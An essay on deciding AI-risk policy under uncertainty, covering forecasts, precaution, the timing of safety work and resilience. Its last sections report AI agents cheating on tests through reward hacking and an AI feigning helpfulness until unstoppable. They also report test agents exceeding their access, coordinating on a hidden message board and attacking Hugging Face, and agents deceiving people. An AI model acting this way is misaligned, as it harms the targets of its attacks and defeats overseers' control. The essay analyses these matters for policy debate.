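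Car insurers estimate risk from past accidents among similar drivers. The estimate depends on which drivers they count as similar, but it might vary by only 20 per cent or so. Choosing comparable cases is harder for a political event such as Greece leaving the euro, which could count as a failed negotiation or as a country withdrawing from a treaty. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these cases about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

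A good theory can make up for a lack of past examples. Scientists have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to wipe out humanity, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technological progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a comparable model of either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing AGI will need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. Even if they are right, their estimates don't show whether people could control AGI.

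Forecasters have only their own judgement to rely on, and their judgements differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another. The median expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts gave 12 per cent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave 0.12 per cent or less. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent machines.

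They also argue that nobody can pick out the best forecasters by their records. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who knows it too but never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. But these figures are for scores averaged over events of every probability. The events the second forecaster put at 1 per cent would happen only half as often as predicted, and a couple of thousand such forecasts would usually be enough to show it. The more serious difficulty is that a forecaster who is good at judging rare events in politics or business may have no skill at judging human extinction.

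They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting. They don't examine reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict what others may do. That principle is about when governments may limit freedom, and a person can fully accept it and still think the danger is large.

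Their conclusion is narrower than the essay's title might suggest. They think these forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, so the essay gives someone choosing a career no reason to disregard them. They also approve of forecasting AI milestones, such as test results or economic effects, because people can check those forecasts. Their objection therefore applies much more to the probability of catastrophe than to when AI will reach a stated level of ability. But they complain that many milestones mean little. In 2024 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

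A reader who commented on the essay added that AI risk has no baseline like the one astronomers have for asteroids. Astronomers can calculate the chance of a strike if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, and judge a deflection programme against that figure. AI companies, however, make their systems more controllable in the ordinary course of building a product that works. A government therefore can't tell from a single probability of doom how much any particular policy would change it.

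### Why ignoring a risk also takes a guess

Scott Alexander argued in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) that not knowing what will happen is no reason to assume it will be fine. He was responding to a version of the view that governments should set AI risk aside until someone has better numbers. The economist Tyler Cowen had written that nobody foresaw what the printing press would do, that nobody can foresee what AI will do either, and that extinction is one distant possibility among many, so society should go ahead. Alexander replied that if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, people would still worry even though they had no idea what was going to happen.

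Alexander considered whether Cowen could appeal to past cases. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none killed everyone, which suggests the risk is close to zero. But about a dozen times, a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier human ancestor, and by Alexander's account it wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a risk close to 100 per cent. Anyone who relies on one of these lists has to justify choosing it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same shortage of comparable cases, which undermines confident low estimates as much as confident high ones.

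Alexander's rule of assigning 50 per cent under total ignorance doesn't solve the problem. He rightly objects to listing a hundred possible outcomes and giving each 1 per cent, since the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Dividing them into "extinction" and "no extinction" is just as arbitrary. His rule is also meant for statements about which a person knows nothing, and people know something about AI. After a lot of thought, he put the chance of extinction at 33 per cent, well above the median in the forecasting tournament.

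A commenter on LessWrong's *Response to Tyler Cowen* pointed out that radical uncertainty about whether AI is safe should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic, so it can't support only one camp. Toby Ord's mayor, in the Forethought essay, makes a similar mistake when he ignores volcanologists' estimate of a 20 per cent chance of an eruption because a quiet year is also credible. If the volcanologists could tell him only that the chance was between 1 and 30 per cent, he would have no better reason to plan for 1 per cent than for 30.

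Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit this fallacy. They want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. But they reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase existential risk. Another commenter asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate, and whether a good policy shouldn't also work well if the risk turns out to be high. They leave their reasons for a later piece, so the essay doesn't answer either question.

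Other defenders of forecasting accept that the numbers are weak but still want to use them. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for unique events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* also defends them. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to an event that happens only once, but they think the available estimates for AI are bad. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and recommends the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would help most with estimating the size of the damage, which experts can work out for a given scenario even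 when they can't agree how likely that scenario is.

### Deciding without exact odds

A government that doesn't trust any one probability estimate can use a range of defensible estimates instead. If a measure would be worth adopting at every probability in that range, the experts' disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000 units, the credible range for its probability runs from 1 to 30 per cent, and a government is considering two measures. Measure A costs 1 unit and would avert 2 per cent of the loss, or 200 units, if the catastrophe would otherwise happen. It is worth buying if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.5 per cent (1/200). Measure B costs 500 units and would avert 20 per cent of the loss, or 2,000 units. It is worth buying only if the chance is above 25 per cent (500/2,000).

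| Chance of catastrophe | Expected gain from A, after its cost | Expected gain from B, after its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | −480 |
| 10% | 19 | −300 |
| 25% | 49 | 0 |
| 30% | 59 | 100 |

Measure A passes throughout the range, so an optimist and a pessimist can both back it without settling their disagreement. Measure B passes only near the top of the range, so someone who wants it has to show that the chance of catastrophe is above 25 per cent, the kind of claim that Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can support.

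The method still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose the range. The median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent lies below the range in the example, and at that figure even A would cost slightly more than it could be expected to save. If the range went down to zero, no measure with any cost could pass. The method therefore works only for people willing to rule out very small probabilities, perhaps because the arguments for them are more likely to be wrong than the catastrophe is to happen. The method also assumes that the measures' effects are known. If A averted only 0.5 per cent of the loss, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe were at least 2 per cent, so it would no longer pass at the bottom of the range.

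Another approach is to ignore probabilities and guard against the worst case. If the catastrophe happens, the total cost is 10,000 units with no measure, 9,801 with A and 8,500 with B. A government following this approach would choose B, even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion. A related rule is to minimise the largest possible regret. A government that skips B and then suffers the catastrophe is 1,500 units worse off than if it had bought B, while one that buys B needlessly wastes 500. This rule also favours B, at any price below 1,000 units. Both rules make sense when people have already ruled out far-fetched dangers. Otherwise, they would justify large payments against anything terrible that someone can describe.

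The precautionary principle is the best-known version of this caution in law and politics. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This would support A, but it doesn't settle what to do about B, because nobody can tell whether B is cost-effective without some idea of how likely the damage is. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its promoters show that it is safe, which could mean an indefinite ban on advanced AI.

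In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out precaution. But they think a government needs a stronger justification when it restricts people to prevent a harm that nobody has yet seen. It needs a stronger one still when it restricts companies instead of the criminals who would misuse their products, or when officials bypass the normal legislative process. One of their examples is the US government's attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s, when it restricted exports, proposed a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

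Cheap or reversible measures therefore need less evidence to justify them than expensive or permanent ones. Suppose the government paid for B in ten yearly payments of 50 units and could cancel at any time. Starting B would then risk 50 units instead of 500. Requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, or protecting employees who disclose dangers, resembles A. A licensing system for all powerful AI resembles B, and may be difficult to dismantle once officials and established companies depend on it. Licensing may still be justified, but its supporters need better evidence than supporters of incident reporting do.

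### When caution costs lives

Another problem with the strong precautionary principle is that delay can also do serious and irreversible damage. If superintelligence could prevent most deaths, as Bostrom thinks, then people die on every day of delay who could have been saved. A rule that forbids any act which might cause a great many deaths would then forbid both building superintelligence and postponing it. To choose between them, we have to judge which danger is larger, and for that we again need at least rough probabilities.

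Bostrom's simplest timing model shows what goes into that comparison. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if someone launched it today, and let *r* be the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. People die at a rate *m*<sub>0</sub> of 1/40 per year before the launch and, if it succeeds, at a rate *m*<sub>1</sub> of 1/1,400 afterwards. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is

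*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Suppose the risk today is 20 per cent. If safety work reduces it by 1 per cent of its current level each year, immediate launch is best because waiting lowers the risk too slowly. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is about eight months. At 50 per cent a year it is about two and a half years, and at 90 per cent it drops to about fifteen months because the work finishes sooner. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is more than nine years.

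These answers depend on numbers that nobody knows. The deaths are well documented, but the claim that superintelligence would prevent them is about as speculative as the claim that it would kill everyone. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 per cent to 33 per cent. In a preface to the paper, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He considers only people now alive, leaves future generations for other work, and doesn't endorse any particular policy.

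The timing of a pause may matter more than its length. In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can test the system itself and use it to help them. A pause at that point therefore gains more safety per day than a pause today. The easy discoveries run out after the first weeks or months, so the best length is often between a few months and a few years. Bostrom also models safety tests and finds that a developer who waits when a system fails and launches when it keeps passing does better than one who fixes the launch date in advance, provided the developer would actually stop after a failure.

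He lists many ways in which a badly designed pause could backfire. If it came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance explosively once the pause ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent. These outcomes have no probabilities attached, and neither do the catastrophes that a pause is supposed to prevent. A sceptic who refuses to act on stories about AI takeover shouldn't accept these stories more readily.

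Delay is a much stronger objection to some precautions than to others. On Bostrom's assumptions, delay is worthwhile only if each year of it reduces the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Reporting incidents or protecting whistleblowers should cause little or no delay. A general five-year pause would cause a great deal, so its supporters have to show that it would bring a correspondingly large gain in safety.

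### Preparing society to absorb the shock

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor prefer what they call resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already proposed that society adapt to AI through a repeated three-step cycle. It started from the observation that many existing approaches concentrated on finding harmful abilities in AI systems and changing how companies develop and release those systems.

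Resilience measures can be useful without any forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. For example, companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening helps against a terrorist who has no AI, and it would still help if AI made biological weapons easier to build, whether in 2028 or 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, and better computer security for schools, hospitals and power grids. They point out that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and that free access to those tools helped defenders as well as attackers.

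The main alternative is nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Treaties can limit access to nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent obstacle for AI, since the basic techniques are widely known and freely available models are only months behind the best. They argue that if limits on access gain only a few months, governments should use those months to strengthen their defences.

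In November, when they founded a research organisation, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly. They reject both the view that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and the view that existing institutions should stay as they are. In medicine, for example, they would ask how to speed up clinical trials so that drugs discovered with AI can reach patients. They want several kinds of defence against AI risks and consider resilience the most neglected. They also plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended AI research. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced.

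In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor ask for policies that do no harm if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. Most of their resilience measures meet that standard, but some of their recommendations do not. They favour competition among AI companies and the release of models that anyone can download and modify, though they admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend both cautiously for now, and want governments to be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once people all over the world have copies of it, so releasing one is among the least reversible choices available.

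Thompson accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument but not their view of the dangers. He thinks extraordinary government action is justified because AI systems develop abilities that even their makers don't expect. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be nearly right about jobs in 2035, but says the more important question is whether AI could change human life more than any earlier technology. In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, Neely (2026) mostly agrees with the November proposal but considers the objection that organisations which redesign themselves quickly can remove controls they later wish they had kept. Neely thinks this doesn't justify doing nothing, because the tools will arrive anyway.

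Resilience is least convincing against a permanent loss of human control. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, but people can't recover from a takeover that leaves them unable to act. Strong defences might still make a takeover less likely by giving a hostile AI fewer vulnerable systems to exploit. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such a catastrophe as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They think research could similarly show whether the true risk from misaligned AI is zero. That is a reason to fund research, and they call for more of it. But the comparison is imperfect, because the danger from AI also depends on what companies and governments decide to do, which nobody can measure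 in advance.

The approach also depends on when advanced AI arrives. The Knight First Amendment Institute reply to Thompson concedes that resilience requires new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for doing these things well. If it takes eight years to secure a country's hospitals and power grids, a government that starts now will finish well before 2040 but will have done only a small part of the work if advanced AI arrives in 2028.

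## Whether to wait until more is known

Preparation that takes eight years has to begin at least eight years before anyone needs it. But people who begin too early may spend those years on the wrong problem, or do slowly what their successors could do quickly with better tools. So some critics think most work on AI risk should wait, even though they accept that advanced AI may one day be dangerous.

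### The argument for leaving it to later

In a February 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might one day die of pollution there, he said, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. Fortune (2016) later reported him saying that he didn't object to other people starting committees to study the danger, but didn't want to be on one.

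Ng said that evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, and that with AI so far off, he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. He pointed out that translation programs had processed more English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated far worse than people, so human-level AI would need very different algorithms. His timeline now looks wrong, since even the slow expert panel thinks AGI will probably arrive this century. But his second point doesn't depend on the timeline, because someone who expects advanced AI in twenty years could still have no idea how to make it safe.

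The economist Robin Hanson has built a general argument on this second point, in the comments on *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and more fully in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) and his own essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). He argues that people have usually learned to control a technology by working with actual examples of it, and nobody yet knows what advanced AI will look like or how it will fit into the economy. Later researchers will know, and they will have more money because funds invested now will grow in the meantime. Hanson compares early safety work to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He concludes that it makes sense to build up a field of research only shortly before people need it.

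Hanson thinks a few people should keep track of AI risk and tell the rest of us if they see it coming. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he suggests that others save their resources or work on better ways to control existing organisations. He also worries that after too many false alarms about AI, people will stop listening before the danger is real.

Hanson accepts one exception to the case for waiting. If a single AI system might suddenly leap from weakness to dominance, people could act only before the leap, and they wouldn't know when it was coming. Even if the leap were two centuries away on average, it would have about a 1 in 200 chance of happening in any given year, which he thinks is high enough to justify doing something now. But he considers such a leap unlikely because innovation mostly comes in small steps. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives, for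 example, rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and even the biggest jumps were a small part of the total improvement. If AI improves in the same way, he expects people to see concrete signs of trouble before it is too late.

The LessWrong post that Hanson was answering lists dangers that don't require a sudden leap. AI's share of the economy might grow quickly by human standards, even if slowly by the standards of AI systems. Making an AI share human aims might also make it more expensive to design and run, so if companies deploy unsafe systems first, safer ones may never catch up. Gradual progress therefore justifies waiting only if it is also slow compared with the time people need to solve the problem.

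### Which work gains from an early start

In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord asked which kinds of work people should do first. He described one effect that favours working later and four that favour working earlier.

Nearsightedness is the effect that favours delay. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to deal with it. Ord imagines a woman who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then discover that another part of AI mattered more, that regulation would have helped more than research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. She wasn't foolish, but she exposed herself to bad luck unnecessarily. Nearsightedness is a reason to postpone direct work on a specific problem, especially technical research that is useful only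 if AI develops in a particular way.

Course setting means finding out whether people are working on the right things and redirecting them if they aren't. A movement might be training specialists for one risk when it needs people who can adapt to several. The sooner someone notices, the less effort the movement wastes, so research into priorities and strategy should come early.

Self-improvement covers anything that makes a person or organisation more effective for a long time with little upkeep. Education is the obvious example, but Ord also includes political influence, better management, and making an organisation less likely to collapse. Someone who gains a skill early has more years to use it.

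Growth means using work now to get more workers or money later. An investment that earns a few per cent a year after inflation can pay for twice as much work in two or three decades. Recruiting can do better, because recruits may recruit others. Ord thought one early hour of building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work, at least until most easily persuaded people have joined. But a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or fall apart, so even growth shouldn't always happen as early as possible.

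Serial depth is the number of steps that people have to complete one after another. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, no matter how many builders there are. Research that requires a long chain of discoveries should therefore start early. Ord was least sure about this effect, because he didn't know how many years ahead such research has to begin, and the business examples he knew of suggested a couple of years at most.

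He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that work on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. If both figures are comparisons with later research, an early hour of recruiting would be worth more than a hundred early hours of research. He made exceptions for research that shows whether a risk is real, attracts academics to the subject, or gives a new movement something concrete to support, because such research helps with course setting and growth.

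These guesses depended on when Ord made them, since surveys then put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. For one hour of recruiting to produce a hundred hours over 20 years, a movement has to grow by about 26 per cent a year. At that rate, an hour produces about 16 hours over 12 years and only 2 over 3 years. Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is now 2038, about 12 years away, and he gives it a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 3. Growth is still valuable on those figures, but much less so than when he wrote the essay.

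Ord also recommended concentrating on growth, self-improvement and course setting "over the next decade", and on specific research after that. That decade ended in 2024, so people who cite his essay as a reason to put off direct research are relying on a schedule that has expired. When the Effective Altruism Forum recently promoted the essay, an editor asked whether people had divided their efforts correctly since it was written. One reader answered that the movement still had too little talent and power for the problems it had taken on, and had several times drained people and money from projects that were helping it grow. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that some of the early growth Ord wanted never happened.

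### Work that takes eight years

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He argued that when to start worrying about a danger depends on how long it will take to prepare as well as on when the danger will come. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, people would start work at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. Russell also thought the Mars comparison was misleading, since people were already spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He compared this to moving the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

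Suppose that making advanced AI safe takes eight years of work.

| When work starts | AI arrives in 5 years | In 10 years | In 15 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Too late | In time | In time | In time |
| In 5 years | Too late | Too late | In time | In time |
| When AI is 3 years away | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late |

If the work takes eight years, people who start now will finish in time unless advanced AI arrives sooner. If they plan to wait until AI is three years away, they will finish five years late, whenever it arrives. They could finish in time only by underestimating how far away AI is and starting at least five years earlier than they intended.

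How much risk a shorter wait adds depends on the forecast. If the work takes eight years and AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, people who start now have a 34 per cent chance of finishing too late. If they wait five years first, the chance rises to 49 per cent. To make up for the delay, they would have to learn enough in those five years to do the work in three.

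Hanson thinks something like this is possible, because solving a problem depends much more on the total resources people devote to it than on the time they take. Several people in the LessWrong discussion disagreed. One compared the problem to inventing general relativity, saying that fifty mediocre physicists couldn't have replaced Einstein and that fifty Einsteins wouldn't have worked fifty times as fast. Another guessed from experience with software that output is proportional to time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that rule, a project that takes ten programmers eight years would need about 460 programmers to finish in three. Investing the money at 5 per cent interest during the five-year wait would pay for only 28 per cent more programmers.

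The same commenter described a case in which Hanson could be right. If the problem needs a single breakthrough that a small team could make, as with public-key encryption, then ten independent teams have nearly ten times the chance of one team, provided each team's chance is small. A large, late increase in funding would help much more with that kind of problem than with one that requires a long chain of discoveries. But money can't quickly produce experienced researchers, and another participant pointed out that talent was already scarcer than funding. Having a researcher do something else for five years also doesn't increase the number of researchers available later.

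Russell's asteroid analogy is a better reply to Ng's claim about distance than to Hanson. Astronomers would know when the asteroid was coming and what they had to move, so engineers could start designing something to move it. People in the year 1000 couldn't have deflected an asteroid even with a thousand years' warning. The most useful thing they could have done was support astronomy and mathematics, which in Ord's terms is growth and self-improvement. So a long lead time is a reason to start work early, though not necessarily on the final solution.

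### When information is worth the delay

Waiting usually makes research better aimed, but AI may arrive before anyone can use the results. Let *k* be the value of doing a piece of research now, as a fraction of its value if people do it later and finish in time. Let *p* be the chance that the later research comes too late. If research done now would be in time either way, waiting has the higher expected value when

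1 − *p* > *k*

If early research is worth a tenth as much as later research, as Ord guesses (*k* = 0.1), waiting is better unless the chance of being too late is above 90 per cent. If early research is worth half as much, waiting is better only when that chance is below 50 per cent, and if it is worth 80 per cent as much, only when the chance is below 20 per cent. The rule slightly overstates the value of early research, since AI might arrive too soon for that to help either.

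In 2014 this comparison strongly favoured waiting, but both numbers have since changed. On Ord's current median estimate for transformative AI, research postponed so that it finishes in 2038 has an even chance of coming too late. Postponing it is then worthwhile only if research done now is worth less than half as much as research done later. Research done now is probably worth much more than a tenth as much, because people can study systems that already do AI research instead of guessing what such systems will be like.

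If the missing information comes from research, postponing research is also a poor way to get it. Suppose a funder has 100 million dollars and is choosing between two approaches that each need 60 million. Only one will work, and picking now gives a 50 per cent chance of success. If a 10 million dollar experiment would show within two years which one works, the funder can run it and still afford that approach. If the funder and everyone else wait, nobody will know more in two years than they do today. Hanson's argument works best for information that other people will produce anyway, such as how companies choose to build AI.

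Scott Alexander considered the same problem in 2015, when readers compared early safety work to Alan Turing trying to stop computer hackers in 1945. Turing might have recommended keeping punch cards in a locked box so that German spies couldn't read them. Alexander was only about 50 per cent confident that useful research was already possible. But he argued that some problems affect many kinds of mind, so people can study them without knowing how future AI will work. One is "wireheading", in which a system that learns from rewards finds a way to give itself the reward without doing the task. People given a button that stimulates certain parts of their brain through electrodes have pressed it thousands of times an hour, and a program that bred other programs produced one that set its own score to an absurdly high number.

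Alexander also doubted that waiting would always make people better informed. An AI that can't escape human control may be helpful because that is the best way to reach its goals, then behave quite differently once nobody can stop it. Researchers who watched it during the safe period would have plenty of evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. He compared this to evolution, which never gave animals a defence against heroin because no animal could make heroin until humans did. This possibility reduces the value of both waiting and studying current systems. It favours theory that doesn't rely on how AI behaves while it is weak, but theory is also the kind of work most exposed to nearsightedness.

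### Recognising the moment to start

A plan to wait until advanced AI is close also requires a way to tell when it is close. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no sign will ever settle the matter. People who see smoke under a door have better evidence of a fire than people who only hear an alarm, but the alarm lets everyone leave without looking foolish. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent responded, compared with only 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks there will be plenty of signs that advanced AI is close, but that people will always be able to argue about what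 they mean.

Yudkowsky also argued that the people closest to an invention often don't see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky's claim is that an invention feels equally far away to anyone who doesn't yet know how to make it, whether it is near or distant. He doesn't claim that whatever experts call distant is actually near, because many of them have said "fifty years" and been right.

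At one conference, after a panel of famous AI researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely wouldn't do within two years. After a silence, two researchers tentatively suggested putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and scoring 80 or 90 per cent on a test of language understanding. A few months later, a new system scored about 70 per cent on that test. This didn't disprove the prediction, but the researcher who made it had less reason to be confident in it. Yudkowsky concluded that confident claims about the distant future of AI mostly weren't based on a worked-out model of progress.

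If experts can't tell when an invention is close, confident short forecasts are as doubtful as confident long ones, and the signs that some people now find alarming might mean less than they think. This uncertainty supports a broad distribution of arrival dates, and waiting is risky because some of those dates are early.

The AI researcher Oren Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", developments that would warn people that human-level AI was coming. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* objected that there may not be enough time between the canaries and AGI. If safety work takes eight years and the canaries appear three years before AGI, work that starts when they appear will finish five years too late. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists several tasks that people once thought would show that AGI was imminent, including chess, Go, art and driving.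 AI has now mastered them, but none became a signal that everyone accepted.

The forecasts of late 2026 support Yudkowsky on this point, because they still differ by decades after all that progress. But they have moved a long way without any alarm, so a person who wants to wait can use them instead of a dramatic event, for example by deciding to start once the chance of AGI within fifteen years passes 10 per cent. Yudkowsky similarly said that anyone who thought nothing could be done yet should have a schedule showing what to start and when, or people would rightly suspect them of procrastinating. The 10 per cent threshold has already been passed, since even the slow panel's answers imply about a 20 per cent chance by 2039.

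### How early research turned out

If Ng and Hanson were right, we should have learned little about the systems of 2026 from research done in the mid-2010s. In 2017, Yudkowsky gave *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that *Timeline of AI safety* calls a landmark, as one example of work that people could already do. One problem it describes is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. In a well-known demonstration from about the same time, a program playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same few targets instead of finishing the race.

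Ten years later, reward hacking contributed to a real attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) names the agents' attempts to cheat on their test as a primary cause, and cites the boat race as an early case of the same behaviour. So researchers identified an important problem about a decade ahead, in programs far simpler than these agents, which people in the year 1000 could not have done for nuclear war.

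But identifying the problem early didn't solve it. OpenAI says it had invested significantly in finding and fixing reward hacks. But when it later reviewed a training run that helped produce the main model behind the attack, it found that training had rewarded complex forms of cheating, which became more common as the run went on. Hanson could also point out that the early researchers learned about reward hacking from actual programs, which is how he thinks people learn to control a technology.

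Work that suited existing systems seems to have lasted best. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI by having people choose which of two behaviours they preferred. Companies later used it to turn raw language models into helpful chatbots such as ChatGPT. It made those systems easier to direct and much easier to sell, so it's hard to say how much it reduced the risk of catastrophe, or whether companies would soon have invented it anyway. Ord gave that last possibility as one reason early work may be worth little.

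More speculative work has a weaker record. In 2020 Yudkowsky's institute announced that a research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed and would no longer be its focus. Alexander's 2015 examples had mixed success. One of them, wireheading, is closely related to the cheating in OpenAI's tests. But he gave equal prominence to decision-theory puzzles, such as how to stop an AI from giving in to Pascal's mugging, and none of the four patterns that OpenAI blames for the attack is of that kind. One incident can't show that such research is useless, since it was meant for much more powerful systems.

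These few cases aren't a representative sample of early research, and nobody can know how the decade would have gone without that research. But they suggest that Ord's guess of a tenth was too low for some research and too high for the rest. The value of early work varied so much between projects that an average is little help in judging whether a particular project should have been delayed.

### Whether people heeded the warnings of 2026

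Hanson expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, and in 2026 there were many. Before the July break-in, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) said that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies.

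OpenAI had its own warning in late May, when one of its teams saw agents reach the internet when they weren't supposed to and leave messages for one another on an improvised message board. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team removed the access it knew about and rebuilt the affected system. But the leaders handling the outage didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant, so OpenAI restarted the tests. The agents soon set up a new board and attacked Hugging Face within days. OpenAI discovered this only after a security alert on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first sightings.

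*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found in the agents' records. About 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat, and 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could trick it. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The investigation covered only one week, and its terms excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

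This time OpenAI reacted quickly. It paused some of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). It also locked away the main model involved, tightened its security and spent more computing power on monitoring its agents' reasoning. It called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Companies can evidently respond to danger once it becomes concrete, as Hanson would predict. But OpenAI took these steps after the attack, and the earlier evidence had not been enough to stop the tests.

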